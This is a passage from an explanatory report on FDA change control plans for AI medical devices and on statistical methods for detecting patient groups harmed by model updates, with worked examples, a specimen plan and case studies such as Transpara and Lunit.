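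The maker writes the plan before any of the updates exist, so it can only predict their effects, but it can often identify which patients are likely to get worse answers. For example, if most new training images will come from newer scanners, the model might become less accurate on images from older ones. Once the maker has written down that risk, the FDA can ask which test addresses it.

### What the guidance asks about groups of patients

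The FDA added much of its advice on patient groups between the 2023 draft of its guidance and the final text of December 2024. Throughout the final text, the agency inserted recommendations that makers consider characteristics such as ethnicity, gender and disease severity, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The components of a plan and the types of change it could cover hardly differed from the draft, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change FDA's Final Predetermined Change Control Plan PCCP Guidance Ditches ML* (2025).

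In Appendix A of the guidance, the FDA asks makers which high-risk groups need evaluation and whether the data represent the intended patients, including people who belong to more than one group. It also asks how makers will detect changes in performance for particular groups after release, and how they will tell users about known biases.

None of the questions asks a maker to count negative flips. The closest asks whether the maker will rerun the updated model on stored data from earlier patients and plans to disclose any clinically meaningful differences in the results. Rerunning the model would show which patients' answers had changed, but not whether the old or new answer was right unless the maker also had a reference standard for those patients. The question also concerns communication with users, not whether to release the update.

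The examples in Appendix B are less helpful. In the monitor and ultrasound examples, the software passes based on its overall results, with no mention of patient groups. In the ventilator example, the software improves for one group of patients, but there is no check on everyone else. The FDA cautions that a real plan would have far more detail. A maker that copied the acceptance criteria from these examples could still release the update that harms group B.

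The wording on patient groups also seems to have changed after the guidance first appeared. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a regulatory consultancy's transcript, shows that the original text listed "gender" among the characteristics to consider. An FDA copy with the same issue date lists "sex" instead. The change would fit a wider pattern, as RAPS (2026) describes the agency revising other guidance after a January 2025 executive order against diversity programmes.

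The August 2025 reissue removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. The December 2024 text had drawn on two of these policies. It took its definition of AI from an executive order, and a longer list of characteristics for makers to consider, including disability and national origin, from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The reissue kept the practical guidance, including a decision flowchart, example scenarios and testing expectations, according to a summary by two lawyers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

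Neither version of the guidance is binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may be unable to sell the device lawfully. A specific test in the plan therefore protects patients in group B better than general advice to consider them does.

### A specimen plan

Suppose the model in the 1,000-patient example checks CT scans for cancer. Group A was scanned on newer machines and group B on an older one. A plan for retraining the model might read as follows, though the numbers are only illustrative and a real plan would be far longer.

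| Part of the plan | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on new CT scans from patients within the intended use. Keep the inputs, architecture and alert threshold the same. Update manually, at most twice a year, with one version for all hospitals. |
| Data management | Collect training scans from at least ten hospitals and test scans from five others. For each scanner group, test on at least 500 patients with cancer and 500 without. Use tissue examination as the reference standard, or two years of follow-up if there was no biopsy. A separate team holds the test scans and tells the developers only whether a version passed. |
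| Retraining | Begin when 5,000 new scans are available or when monitoring shows a fall in accuracy. Train on the old and new scans together. |
| Performance evaluation | Run the update, the authorised version and the last released version on the same patients. Overall sensitivity and specificity must not fall, and at least one must rise. Neither may fall by more than 3 points in either scanner group. Two radiologists review every cancer that an earlier version found and the update missed. |
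| Failed criteria | Record the failure and do not release the update. Test no more than two versions on the same set of scans. |
| Update procedures | Send hospitals the results for each scanner group before installation. Monitor both groups after release. Keep the previous version ready for a rollback. |
| Impact assessment | Expected benefit: fewer missed cancers and false alarms. Main risk: the model loses accuracy on the older scanner as newer scans come to dominate the training data. Control: the separate limit for each scanner group. |

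The update from the earlier example would fail this plan because it lowered accuracy in group B by 8 points. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so if it fell by 8 points on the same patients, at least one of the two must have fallen by 8 points or more, which exceeds the 3-point limit.

All the hospitals would then keep the old version, including those with only newer scanners, and group A would have to wait for its improvement. The maker could not update those hospitals alone, because under this plan every hospital gets the same version. If the maker had planned for local updates, it could have helped group A without harming group B, but it would have had to maintain two versions.

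The plan also does not prevent all harm. Group B could still be up to 3 points worse off than with the authorised version. The radiologists' review might also find a cluster of newly missed cancers unrelated to the scanner, in patients nobody had thought of as a group. The specimen does not state what the maker must do in that case, and a real plan should.

### How many devices have a plan

Retraining was rare among authorised devices before PCCPs became established. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2024) found that only 6 of 416 AI devices (1.4%) were reported to have been retrained on new data.

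Most AI devices still have no authorised plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

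The share of AI devices cleared with a change control plan may be rising. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* puts it at 10.2% of new AI clearances by 2025, though IntuitionLabs is a vendor repeating another company's figure. Even at that rate, plans would cover a small minority of the devices in use. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after release, and makers generally lock them once they are on the market.

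Counts based on the FDA's database may also miss some plans. Beacon Biosignals, a US company, makes the Dreem 3S, a headband that records brain activity during sleep. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists "No" under authorised plans for the headband's November 2024 clearance. Yet the summary on Innolitics' website shows that the main purpose of that application was to add a plan. Beacon announced the plan's authorisation on 3 December 2024, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's notice *FDA authorizes Dreem 3S algorithm updates*.

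It is hard to tell from these figures whether makers now retrain more often than Wu and colleagues found. A plan lets a maker update its model, but the maker may never do so. Updates made under a plan need no new application, so they may not appear in the FDA's list of clearances. More plans could therefore lead to more retraining while making it harder to detect for researchers who rely on that list.

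The reasons for the low uptake are also uncertain. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with differing levels of experience could generally obtain a plan, and concluded that other, unidentified barriers must exist. One may be the work of writing a plan. Lawyers quoted in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) warned companies not to underestimate how long it takes.

Another possible reason is disagreement over what counts as an improvement. In a reply to Quinn on Elsmar, an online forum, an anonymous poster complained that the FDA had cut back colleagues' plans until the colleagues gave up. The poster imagined a model that gets eight of ten test problems right, and an update that solves the two it missed but now fails problem 5. The poster thought the FDA should allow this update but does not understand why. This is weak evidence about how the FDA behaves, but it shows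 why a developer and a regulator might disagree, since problem 5 could stand for a cancer that the old version would have found.

### What the public can see of a plan

The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. Makers can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Of the plans Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% had a publicly reported list of changes, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. The most common notification method was a change to the labelling or instructions, used in 70% of the notification plans. Only 30% used direct correspondence, so some doctors could miss an update unless they reread the instructions.

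These percentages do not measure how strict the tests are. A public summary can mention a protocol without giving the largest loss it allows in any group of patients.

SleepStageML, another Beacon product, assigns stages of sleep from recordings of brain activity, and a clinician reviews the results. The FDA cleared it on 8 March 2024. Beacon says in an announcement carried by TMCnet (2024) that, under the product's change control plan, every update must pass strict validation tests and perform better than the originally cleared version. Comparing updates with that version prevents a gradual decline in whatever Beacon measures. But if Beacon measures only average performance, an update could pass while doing worse for patients with a particular sleep disorder.

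GE HealthCare's plan covers a different sort of change. Its MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0 outlines parts of the body on scans to help clinicians plan radiotherapy. GE HealthCare (2026) announced on 4 June that the FDA had cleared the software with a PCCP. The plan will help the company extend its models to more parts of the body and more types of scan, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (2026). If GE HealthCare adds a separate model for a new part of the body, existing patients should be unaffected. If it retrains a shared model, outlines that were already good could get worse, so it would need to retest those too.

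### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve offers a rare look at the results of an actual update. The software, from the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its first version used only the scan. The second adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on the first version if any of these is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include IMVARIA staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients.

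Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, gains small enough to be due to chance. The update met the plan's requirements, which were to reach the same targets as the original device (sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%) and to be no more than 10 points worse than the original on either measure. On its own, the 10-point margin would be generous for a test that finds 41% of cases, since a 10-point loss in sensitivity would mean missing nearly a quarter of the patients it had been finding.

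The two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients. The published percentages imply that the update corrected 8 wrong answers and introduced 2 new errors. Both new errors were in the group of 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the more detailed images Fibresolve is meant for. The update corrected 5 answers in that group, so even there it fixed more errors than it introduced.

Two weaknesses limit what the test shows about losses in particular groups. IMVARIA reused the patients on whom it had tested the first version, so the result is not an independent check. The plan also called for comparing the two versions in subgroups before release, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup results as exploratory and unsuitable for claims about any particular group. Only 83 of the 300 patients had the disease, so dividing them by age, sex, scanner and lung function left too few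 in each group to rule out a substantial loss.

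## Measuring which patients get worse answers

To find out which patients an update harms, a tester has to run the old and new versions on the same patients and keep both answers for each one. Separate accuracy figures are not enough. In the 1,000-patient example, the old version answers correctly for 850 patients and the new one for 880. With those totals, there could be anywhere from 0 to 120 negative flips, with 120 occurring if the old version was right for every patient the new one gets wrong.

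### Counting flips

Suppose the maker compares the two versions case by case and finds 30 negative flips. Every patient then belongs in one of four rows:

| | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under both versions | 820 | 747 | 73 |
| Right before, wrong now (negative flip) | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong before, right now (positive flip) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Wrong under both versions | 90 | 79 | 11 |
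| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Group B has a tenth of the patients but 12 of the 30 negative flips.

Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips:

Negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ all cases

This is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%, for everyone. It is 2% in group A and 12% in group B, so a patient in group B is six times as likely to lose a right answer.

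Part of that difference arises because the new version makes more errors in group B. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the expected rate in group B would be 85% × 23%, or about 20%, and the actual rate of 12% is about three-fifths of that. For everyone together, the expected rate would be 85% × 12%, or about 10%, and the actual rate of 3% is less than a third of that. So even allowing for its lower accuracy in group B, the new version keeps a smaller share of the old version's correct answers there than it does overall.

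A second measure, backward trust compatibility, is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version keeps:

Backward trust compatibility = right under both versions ÷ right under the old version

For all patients, this is 820 ÷ 850, or 96.5%. For group B it is 73 ÷ 85, or 86%, so the update lost about one in seven of the group's right answers. The name refers to doctors, who learn from experience when they can rely on a model and may misjudge this after the model changes.

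Both measures ignore positive flips. A maker could get a perfect score on each by releasing the old version again under a new name, so a tester should also report the answers that the update corrected.

According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories. A maker that teaches a model to recognise an extra disease should therefore recheck how well the model recognises the diseases it already covered.

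### Flips in a breast-screening update

Few studies of medical images publish the full four-way count for a commercial update. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) do so in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. They ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Transpara scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and a score of 10 means high risk.

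| | Cancers found at screening | Cancers found between screenings |
|---|---|---|
| Top score from both versions | 631 | 66 |
| Top score lost in the update | 11 | 24 |
| Top score gained in the update | 58 | 23 |
| Top score from neither version | 37 | 87 |
| Total | 737 | 200 |

The update clearly helped with the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Of the 200 cancers that came to light later, the old version gave 90 the top score and the new one gave it to 89, but 47 cancers gained or lost it. The new version kept 98% of the old one's top scores for cancers found at screening, but only 73% for those found later.

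The importance of the 24 lost top scores is harder to judge. Some cancers found between screenings were not visible on the earlier mammogram, and the old version may have scored those highly by luck. Checking where each version had marked a suspicious area on the image might have settled this, but Larsen and colleagues did not do so. The 11 losses in the first column are fewer but more puzzling, because in 3 of them both radiologists had rated the suspicion of cancer as at least intermediate.

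### Separating missed disease from false alarms

A negative flip can be a newly missed cancer or a new false alarm, and the flip rate counts them equally. A tester can separate them by making the four-way table twice, once for patients with the condition and once for those without it.

An update can reduce missed diagnoses while increasing false alarms, or the reverse. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, used the same 996 CT scans to compare two Siemens prototypes that detect bleeding in the skull. The later prototype missed 12 bleeds instead of 23 but raised 44 false alarms instead of 22. Overall accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.4%, so a maker who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the later prototype even though it found 11 more bleeds.

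The later prototype also appears to have found all 80 bleeds that the earlier one detected. If so, all of the negative flips, at least 22, were false alarms. A radiologist can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the scan, though each one takes time.

### How the alert threshold changes the count

Flip rates and backward trust compatibility need yes-or-no answers, so they depend on each version's threshold. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a program that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It used X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive laboratory test. The newer version ranked people slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.76, but it gave higher scores to both people with tuberculosis and people without it.

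| | Missed cases | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, threshold 0.217 | 27 | 1,315 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| New version, same threshold | 10 | 1,868 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| New version, threshold 0.480 | 27 | 1,380 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

At the old threshold, the update adds 553 false alarms, so the negative flip rate is at least 20%, and accuracy drops from 50% to 31%. With the threshold raised to 0.480, the flip rate could be as low as 2.4%. A clinic that installed the update without changing the threshold would send over a third more people for laboratory tests. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers have given screening programmes little guidance about this.

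A tester should therefore count flips at the thresholds that hospitals will use after the update. That is difficult if each hospital chooses its own, or if doctors use the scores to decide whom to see first, without a threshold.

### Comparing how two versions rank patients

In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) proposed a measure that needs no threshold. They illustrated the problem with relying on a threshold using two models that both rank every patient perfectly. Backward trust compatibility between them can still be 1/2, 3/4 or 1, depending only on where the tester sets the new model's threshold.

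Their alternative uses pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher score to the patient with the condition. Rank-based compatibility, written Cᴿ, is the share of the old version's correctly ranked pairs that the new version also ranks correctly:

Cᴿ = Σ 1(oᵢ < oⱼ) × 1(uᵢ < uⱼ) ÷ Σ 1(oᵢ < oⱼ)

Here o is a patient's score from the old version and u is the score from the updated one. The sums cover every pair of a patient i without the condition and a patient j with it. 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

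In the worked figure, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 of them correctly and the new one 28. The new version corrects three of the old one's four mistakes but misranks one pair that the old one ranked correctly, so Cᴿ is 25/26, or 96%. With each version's threshold set for the best accuracy, the old version classifies 9 of the 11 patients correctly and the new one 10. The new version classifies 8 of those 9 correctly, so backward trust compatibility is 8/9, or 89%.

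Cᴿ also has a lower bound, provided that both versions rank better than chance and the new one is at least as good as the old:

Cᴿ ≥ (AUROC of old + AUROC of new − 1) ÷ AUROC of old

In the figure, the new version gets only 2 of the 30 pairs wrong. Even if the old version had been right about both, the new one would still keep 24 of the 26 pairs the old one got right, so Cᴿ could not have been lower than 92%. A high Cᴿ may therefore mean only that both versions are accurate, and a tester should report it next to its lower bound.

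Ötles and colleagues tested the measure on models that predict deaths in intensive care. They generated 150 ordinary updates at a time and chose the one with the best balance of AUROC and compatibility. The chosen updates had an average Cᴿ of 0.947, so they still reversed about one in 19 of the pairs the old model had ranked correctly. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows what Cᴿ value is good enough.

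They suggest backward trust compatibility for models that send an alert at a fixed threshold, and Cᴿ for models that doctors use to rank patients. Using Cᴿ alone for a model that sends alerts would be risky because, like the AUROC, it does not detect when patients lose alerts after a maker rescales the scores.

### Calibration, and who drops off the list

Flip counts also don't reflect the size of the risk estimates. To check calibration by group, a tester adds up the predicted risks in each group and compares the total with the number of patients who had the event. If the new version predicts 30 cancers in group B and there are 20, it overestimates that group's risk by 50%, even if its total for all patients is correct.

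However, better calibration does not guarantee that a group is better served. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts, three hours after a patient arrives at the emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. The update added laboratory results, which about one patient in six did not yet have. They compared the updated model with one retrained on only the old kinds of data, to separate the effect of the new data from that of ordinary retraining.

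| Visits with no laboratory results | Ordinary retraining | Update with laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of admission (actual rate 22.7%) | 33.9% | 26.7% |
| Pairs of these patients newly ranked wrongly | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| Admitted patients on a list of the riskiest 20% of all visits | 18.8% | 4.2% |

Calibration improved, and the order within the untested group changed little. But almost none of these patients stayed on the list, because the model had learned that doctors order fewer tests for people who seem well, and because tested patients moved above them. Among all admitted patients, the share on the list rose from 35.9% to 38.4%. Results at a second hospital were almost the same, and the share of untested patients who were on the list there fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

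A tester who measured calibration and Cᴿ within the group would have found little wrong. The harm appears only when patients in the group are ranked against everyone else for places on the list, so Siddappa and colleagues recommend also reporting how many sick patients in each group make the list. Their study also shows how an update can create a group, since the model had no basis for treating untested patients differently until the maker added laboratory data.

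### Instability over repeated updates

A maker with an authorised plan may retrain its model many times, and the same patients could keep getting different answers. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four public US datasets on 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes who wore continuous glucose monitors. The model classified each week as high or low risk. A high-risk week had more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

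They split each dataset by date into six batches with different patients in each, and compared four strategies:

- Retrain from scratch on all earlier batches.
- Retrain on the latest batch only.
- Retrain on a random sample of all earlier data, about the size of one batch.
- Never retrain.

The first and third strategies had the highest average AUROCs, at 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the other two. Retraining on everything also gave the answers that depended least on which patients were in the training data.

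Between successive versions, 0% to 7% of predictions changed. These figures include corrections, so they are not comparable with the 3% negative flip rate in the running example. Bilionis and colleagues called a person's predictions unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped over the series of updates, which in their set-up meant at least one flip.

| Share of people with unstable predictions | | |
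|---|---|---|
| Age | Older: 4.2% | Younger: 1.3% |
| Sex | Female: 5.2% | Male: 4.2% |
| Household income | Lower: 5.4% | Higher: 3.6% |
| Caregiver's education | Lower: 5.1% | Higher: 4.4% |

These differences are uncertain. If half of the 496 participants were female, the gap between the sexes would be two or three people. The age gap is larger, and Bilionis and colleagues say the pattern held in several of the datasets, but they report no significance tests for these comparisons. The model was also weak, with an AUROC of about 0.65. Predictions for a group with more patients near the threshold would flip more often under almost any update, regardless of why those patients were near it.

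Retraining on the latest batch produced the smallest gap in sensitivity between the sexes, at 13 percentage points compared with 16 to 21 for the other strategies. This fits poorly with the study's conclusion that retraining this way consistently widened the gaps between groups. The study is a good reason to measure flips separately for each group, but it does not establish which groups will fare worst elsewhere.

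A maker can train several copies of each version to tell a harmful change from the ordinary randomness of training. Lockfisch and colleagues did this with 50 smaller and 50 larger networks for each of five kinds of medical image. On breast ultrasound, the larger networks were 4.4 points more accurate on average, but 31% of the images switched from all 50 copies agreeing to some disagreeing, or the reverse. Some of these were images that every small network had got right. On chest X-rays, average accuracy hardly changed, but 5% of the images switched.

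The results also depend on which patients are in the test set. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes separately measuring how much a model gains at each update, how much it could gain by adapting to changed data, and how much it retains from before. As hospitals replace the older scanner used for group B, the maker has to keep enough of the old scans to measure retention for that group.

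### Groups that nobody recorded

The data often do not record the groups a tester needs to compare. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with results by age.

Even when the records are good, a loss may be concentrated among patients with a particular combination of characteristics, as a gain was in the tuberculosis study. The newer version ranked men, older people and people with past tuberculosis more accurately than the old one had. But when Codlin and colleagues combined the three characteristics into eight groups, the only statistically significant gain was among older men who had had tuberculosis before, where the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.72.

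Groups defined by combinations of characteristics soon become too small to test. The largest fall in the same study, from 0.90 to 0.81, was among younger women with past tuberculosis, but there were only 54 of them, and only 3 had a positive test. Failing to detect harm in such a small group also does not show that the update is safe for it. This distinction is central to *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026).

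Software can also search for the groups. In the method Bissoto and colleagues used, a general-purpose image model first turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A clustering program then sorts the X-rays into groups that look alike and receive similar predictions from the medical model. Finally, the tester measures the medical model's performance in each group and looks for anything the group's members have in common.

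They applied this to a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 22,281 test images. In groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. In the 15 groups that the software found, it ranged from 10% to 98%. One of the worst-performing groups included many patients with pacemakers, which the original dataset did not record.

In the group with the most extreme result, the model called nearly every heart enlarged, giving a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. These figures are weaker evidence of a problem than they appear, because the software used the model's predictions to form the groups. A group made up largely of positive predictions will almost automatically have high sensitivity and low specificity. The group's low AUROC, 0.67, is better evidence of a real weakness.

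An earlier experiment, reported in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason to trust the method. The researchers added artificial marks to X-rays to create known hidden groups, and the software found groups on which the model performed about as well as it did on the known ones. On real photographs of skin lesions, the software found a group of 738 images, all but 17 of them benign, on which the model was right only 5% of the time.

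Neither study compared two versions of a model. To adapt the method, a tester could take the patients for whom the old version was right and search for clusters with many negative flips. A search through enough clusters will find a bad one by chance, so the tester would have to confirm the result on other patients. Someone would also have to work out what the patients in the cluster have in common. Bissoto and colleagues found two groups of patients with tubes or other support devices for which the model's sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points, and nothing in the records explained why. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) tries to avoid such groups by tying the search to characteristics that a person can interpret. If nobody can describe a group, the maker cannot warn doctors about it but can still hold back the update and investigate.

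### When the right answer is disputed

All these counts assume the reference standard is correct. In *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, two radiologists disagreed about whether 16 of 265 lung nodules (6%) needed action. That disagreement rate is twice the negative flip rate in the running example.

When a model answers only yes or no, a tester can count flips by checking only the cases where the two versions disagree. One version must be right in each of these cases and the other wrong, so each is a flip. In the example, the versions disagree about 90 of the 1,000 patients. A panel of experts could review those 90, without knowing which version gave which answer, and count the flips in each direction.

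*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* used a similar shortcut for bleeding in the skull. Two radiologists and three AI programs all found no bleed in 3,517 of 3,902 scans, so experts judged only the other 385. Of those, 176 showed a bleed.

Without such a review, errors in the reference standard distort the counts of negative and positive flips. Suppose the true counts are 30 negative and 60 positive flips, and the standard is wrong at random for 6% of these 90 patients. Each error turns one kind of flip into the other, so the tester would expect to count about 32 negative flips and 58 positive ones. But the patients on whom two versions disagree are often the ones on whom doctors disagree too. If the standard were wrong for 20% of the 90 patients, the expected counts would be 36 and 54, and the apparent net gain would be 18 patients instead of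 the true 30.

Errors in the reference standard that fall mainly on one group are worse, because they can create a false appearance of lost accuracy in that group or hide a real loss. The laboratory test in the tuberculosis study can stay positive for years after successful treatment, and the new version seemed to improve most for people with past tuberculosis. Some of that improvement might be better recognition of old scars. Reviewing only the cases where the two versions disagree would not fully solve this, because it would miss patients whom both versions and the reference standard get wrong.

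## Setting the test an update must pass

After counting the flips, the maker still needs a rule for deciding whether to release the update. The counts would differ somewhat in another sample of patients, so the rule has to allow for chance. The maker also has to decide how large a loss is acceptable, which groups must pass separately, and which earlier version to compare the update with.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

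An update passes a superiority test if there is convincing evidence that the new version is better. When both versions have run on the same patients, only the flips count, because a patient whom both get right or both get wrong favours neither. If the versions were equally accurate, positive and negative flips would be equally likely. The 1,000-patient example had 60 positive flips and 30 negative ones. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in about 2 of every 1,000 tests (p ≈ 0.002), so the overall gain is clear.

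Testing both versions on the same patients matters because, with two separate sets, one might contain easier cases. If the maker had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 patients and found the same accuracies, 85% and 88%, p would be about 0.05.

A non-inferiority test looks for convincing evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a fixed amount, the non-inferiority margin. The tester estimates the change in accuracy and calculates a range of plausible values around it. The update passes only if even the worst value in the range is within the margin. For n patients:

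Change = (positive flips − negative flips) ÷ n

95% interval ≈ change ± 1.96 × √(all flips − (positive flips − negative flips)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For all patients together, the interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to about 5. Group B had 4 positive flips and 12 negative ones among 100 patients, so its estimated loss is 8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 15.7. With a 5-point margin, the update fails for group B.

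Makers can combine the non-inferiority and superiority tests. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) counts an update as acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. For example, an update might have to raise sensitivity without lowering specificity by more than the non-inferiority margin.

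The FDA sets no standard margin for updates, but it asks makers which clinical considerations their acceptance criteria are based on. A margin in percentage points, such as Fibresolve's 10 points, can look smaller than it is. For example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% raises the number of missed patients by half. Statistics cannot determine how much loss is acceptable, so choosing a margin is partly a judgement.

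### Why failing to find harm does not show safety

An exact test of group B's 12 negative flips against its 4 positive ones gives a p-value of about 0.08. That is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a maker could truthfully report no statistically significant harm to group B, even though the best estimate is a loss of 8 points and the true loss could be almost twice that. The interval above just excludes zero because it is an approximation, and with only 16 flips the two methods can disagree slightly.

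Zhang and colleagues separate three rules that are easy to confuse. With a 5-point margin, they give different results for group B:

| The maker releases the update if... | Group B's result | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| the estimated loss is within the margin | Estimated loss: 8 points | No |
| the test does not prove a loss beyond the margin | Smallest plausible loss: 0.3 points | Yes |
| the test proves that any loss is within the margin | Largest plausible loss: 15.7 points | No |

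A maker that can release an update unless the test proves harm has a reason to test fewer patients, because a smaller test gives a wider interval, which makes harm harder to prove. In one calculation by Zhang and colleagues, an update lowers a group's score by 20 points, the margin is 5 points, and the test is imprecise (a standard error of 10 points). The maker would release the update 56% of the time under this rule, but less than 0.1% of the time if it had to prove that the loss was within the margin.

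### How many patients the test needs

The required number of patients depends on the margin and on how many answers the update changes:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of answers that flip ÷ margin²

The 1.96 means that an update whose true loss equals the margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 means that an update that makes no real difference has an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. In group B, 16% of answers flipped, so a 5-point margin requires about 500 patients from that group.

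| Margin | Patients needed if 16% of answers flip | If 5% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 500 | 160 |
| 3 points | 1,400 | 440 |
| 1 point | 12,600 | 3,900 |

An update that changes fewer answers therefore needs fewer patients to prove it safe. But with a 5-point margin, an update that truly lowers group B's score by 2 points has only 3 points to spare, so it needs about 1,400 patients to have an 80% chance of passing.

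Group B makes up a tenth of patients, so an ordinary sample would need about 5,000 people to include 500 from the group. The maker could instead recruit extra patients from group B, and the FDA asks makers whether they plan to do this.

The specimen plan in the section on PCCPs tests 500 patients with cancer and 500 without in each scanner group, and allows sensitivity and specificity to fall by up to 3 points. It does not specify whether this limit applies to the measured loss or to the largest plausible loss. If it applies to the measured loss and 16% of answers flip, an update with a true loss of 5 points has about a one in eight chance of passing. If it applies to the largest plausible loss, the maker must prove that the true loss is under 3 points, and 500 patients are enough only when fewer than 6% of answers flip. A real plan should specify which loss the limit applies to.

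### Testing many groups

Suppose the maker tests for harm in 20 groups, with a 5% error rate for each. If the tests are independent, an update that harms nobody still has a 64% chance of causing at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests, here giving 0.25% for each group. This prevents most false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect.

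The correction is dangerous if the maker releases every update that raises no alarm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that cost one group 2.2 points when the margin was 2 points, with 512 test cases per group. Without proof of harm, the maker released it in 92.7% of simulations with one group and in 99.7% with 32, because the correction had made the alarm less sensitive. When every group had to pass a non-inferiority test, the maker released it in only 2.6% of the simulations with 32 groups. (The loss exceeded the margin by just 0.2 points, so these figures show how the rules behave near the limit, not how often they would let through a large loss.)

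No correction for multiple testing is necessary when an update must pass a non-inferiority test in every group. An update is unacceptable if its loss exceeds the margin in at least one group. Such an update can be released only if it passes that group's test, however well it does in the other 19, and the chance of this is at most the error rate of a single test. This also holds if the groups overlap.

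Good updates often fail when they must pass in every group. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 groups, and the results are independent, it has about a 1% chance of passing in all of them. Raising that overall chance to 80% would take about 1,150 patients per group instead of 500.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their procedure on real images of handwritten digits, with each digit as a group and 35 to 37 test images per digit. In their procedure, the maker chooses a new version using development data, tests it once on separate cases, and keeps the old version if any group fails. Every proposed update failed, even when the new versions were more accurate on average, partly because the procedure used a very cautious statistical bound. By their formula, a 5-point margin could require about 8,100 patients in a single group, compared with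 500 by the approximation above. Exact tests for right-or-wrong answers need fewer patients, but nobody has yet shown that the procedure can approve a useful update to a medical model.

A maker with too few patients in some groups has several options, all with drawbacks. One is to pool information across groups, which moves each group's estimate towards the average, and moves it further for smaller groups. Suppose that, judging from past updates, the true change in a group is typically within about 3 points of the average, which here is a gain of 3 points. Group B's estimated loss would then shrink from 8 points to about 1, with an interval from a gain of 4 to a loss of 6. The update would still narrowly fail a test with a 5-point margin. Pooling is reasonable if group B's bad result was mostly chance, but it hides much of the harm if the new version really does perform worse with the older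 scanner.

The maker could also rank the groups before the test, starting with those where a loss is most likely or most dangerous. It would test them in that order and stop at the first failure. It could claim the update is safe for the groups that passed, and the chance of making any false claim would be no higher than with a single test. This would be useful if the maker could release the update only for those groups and keep the old version for the rest. But groups low on the list may never be tested, so the ranking needs a medical justification.

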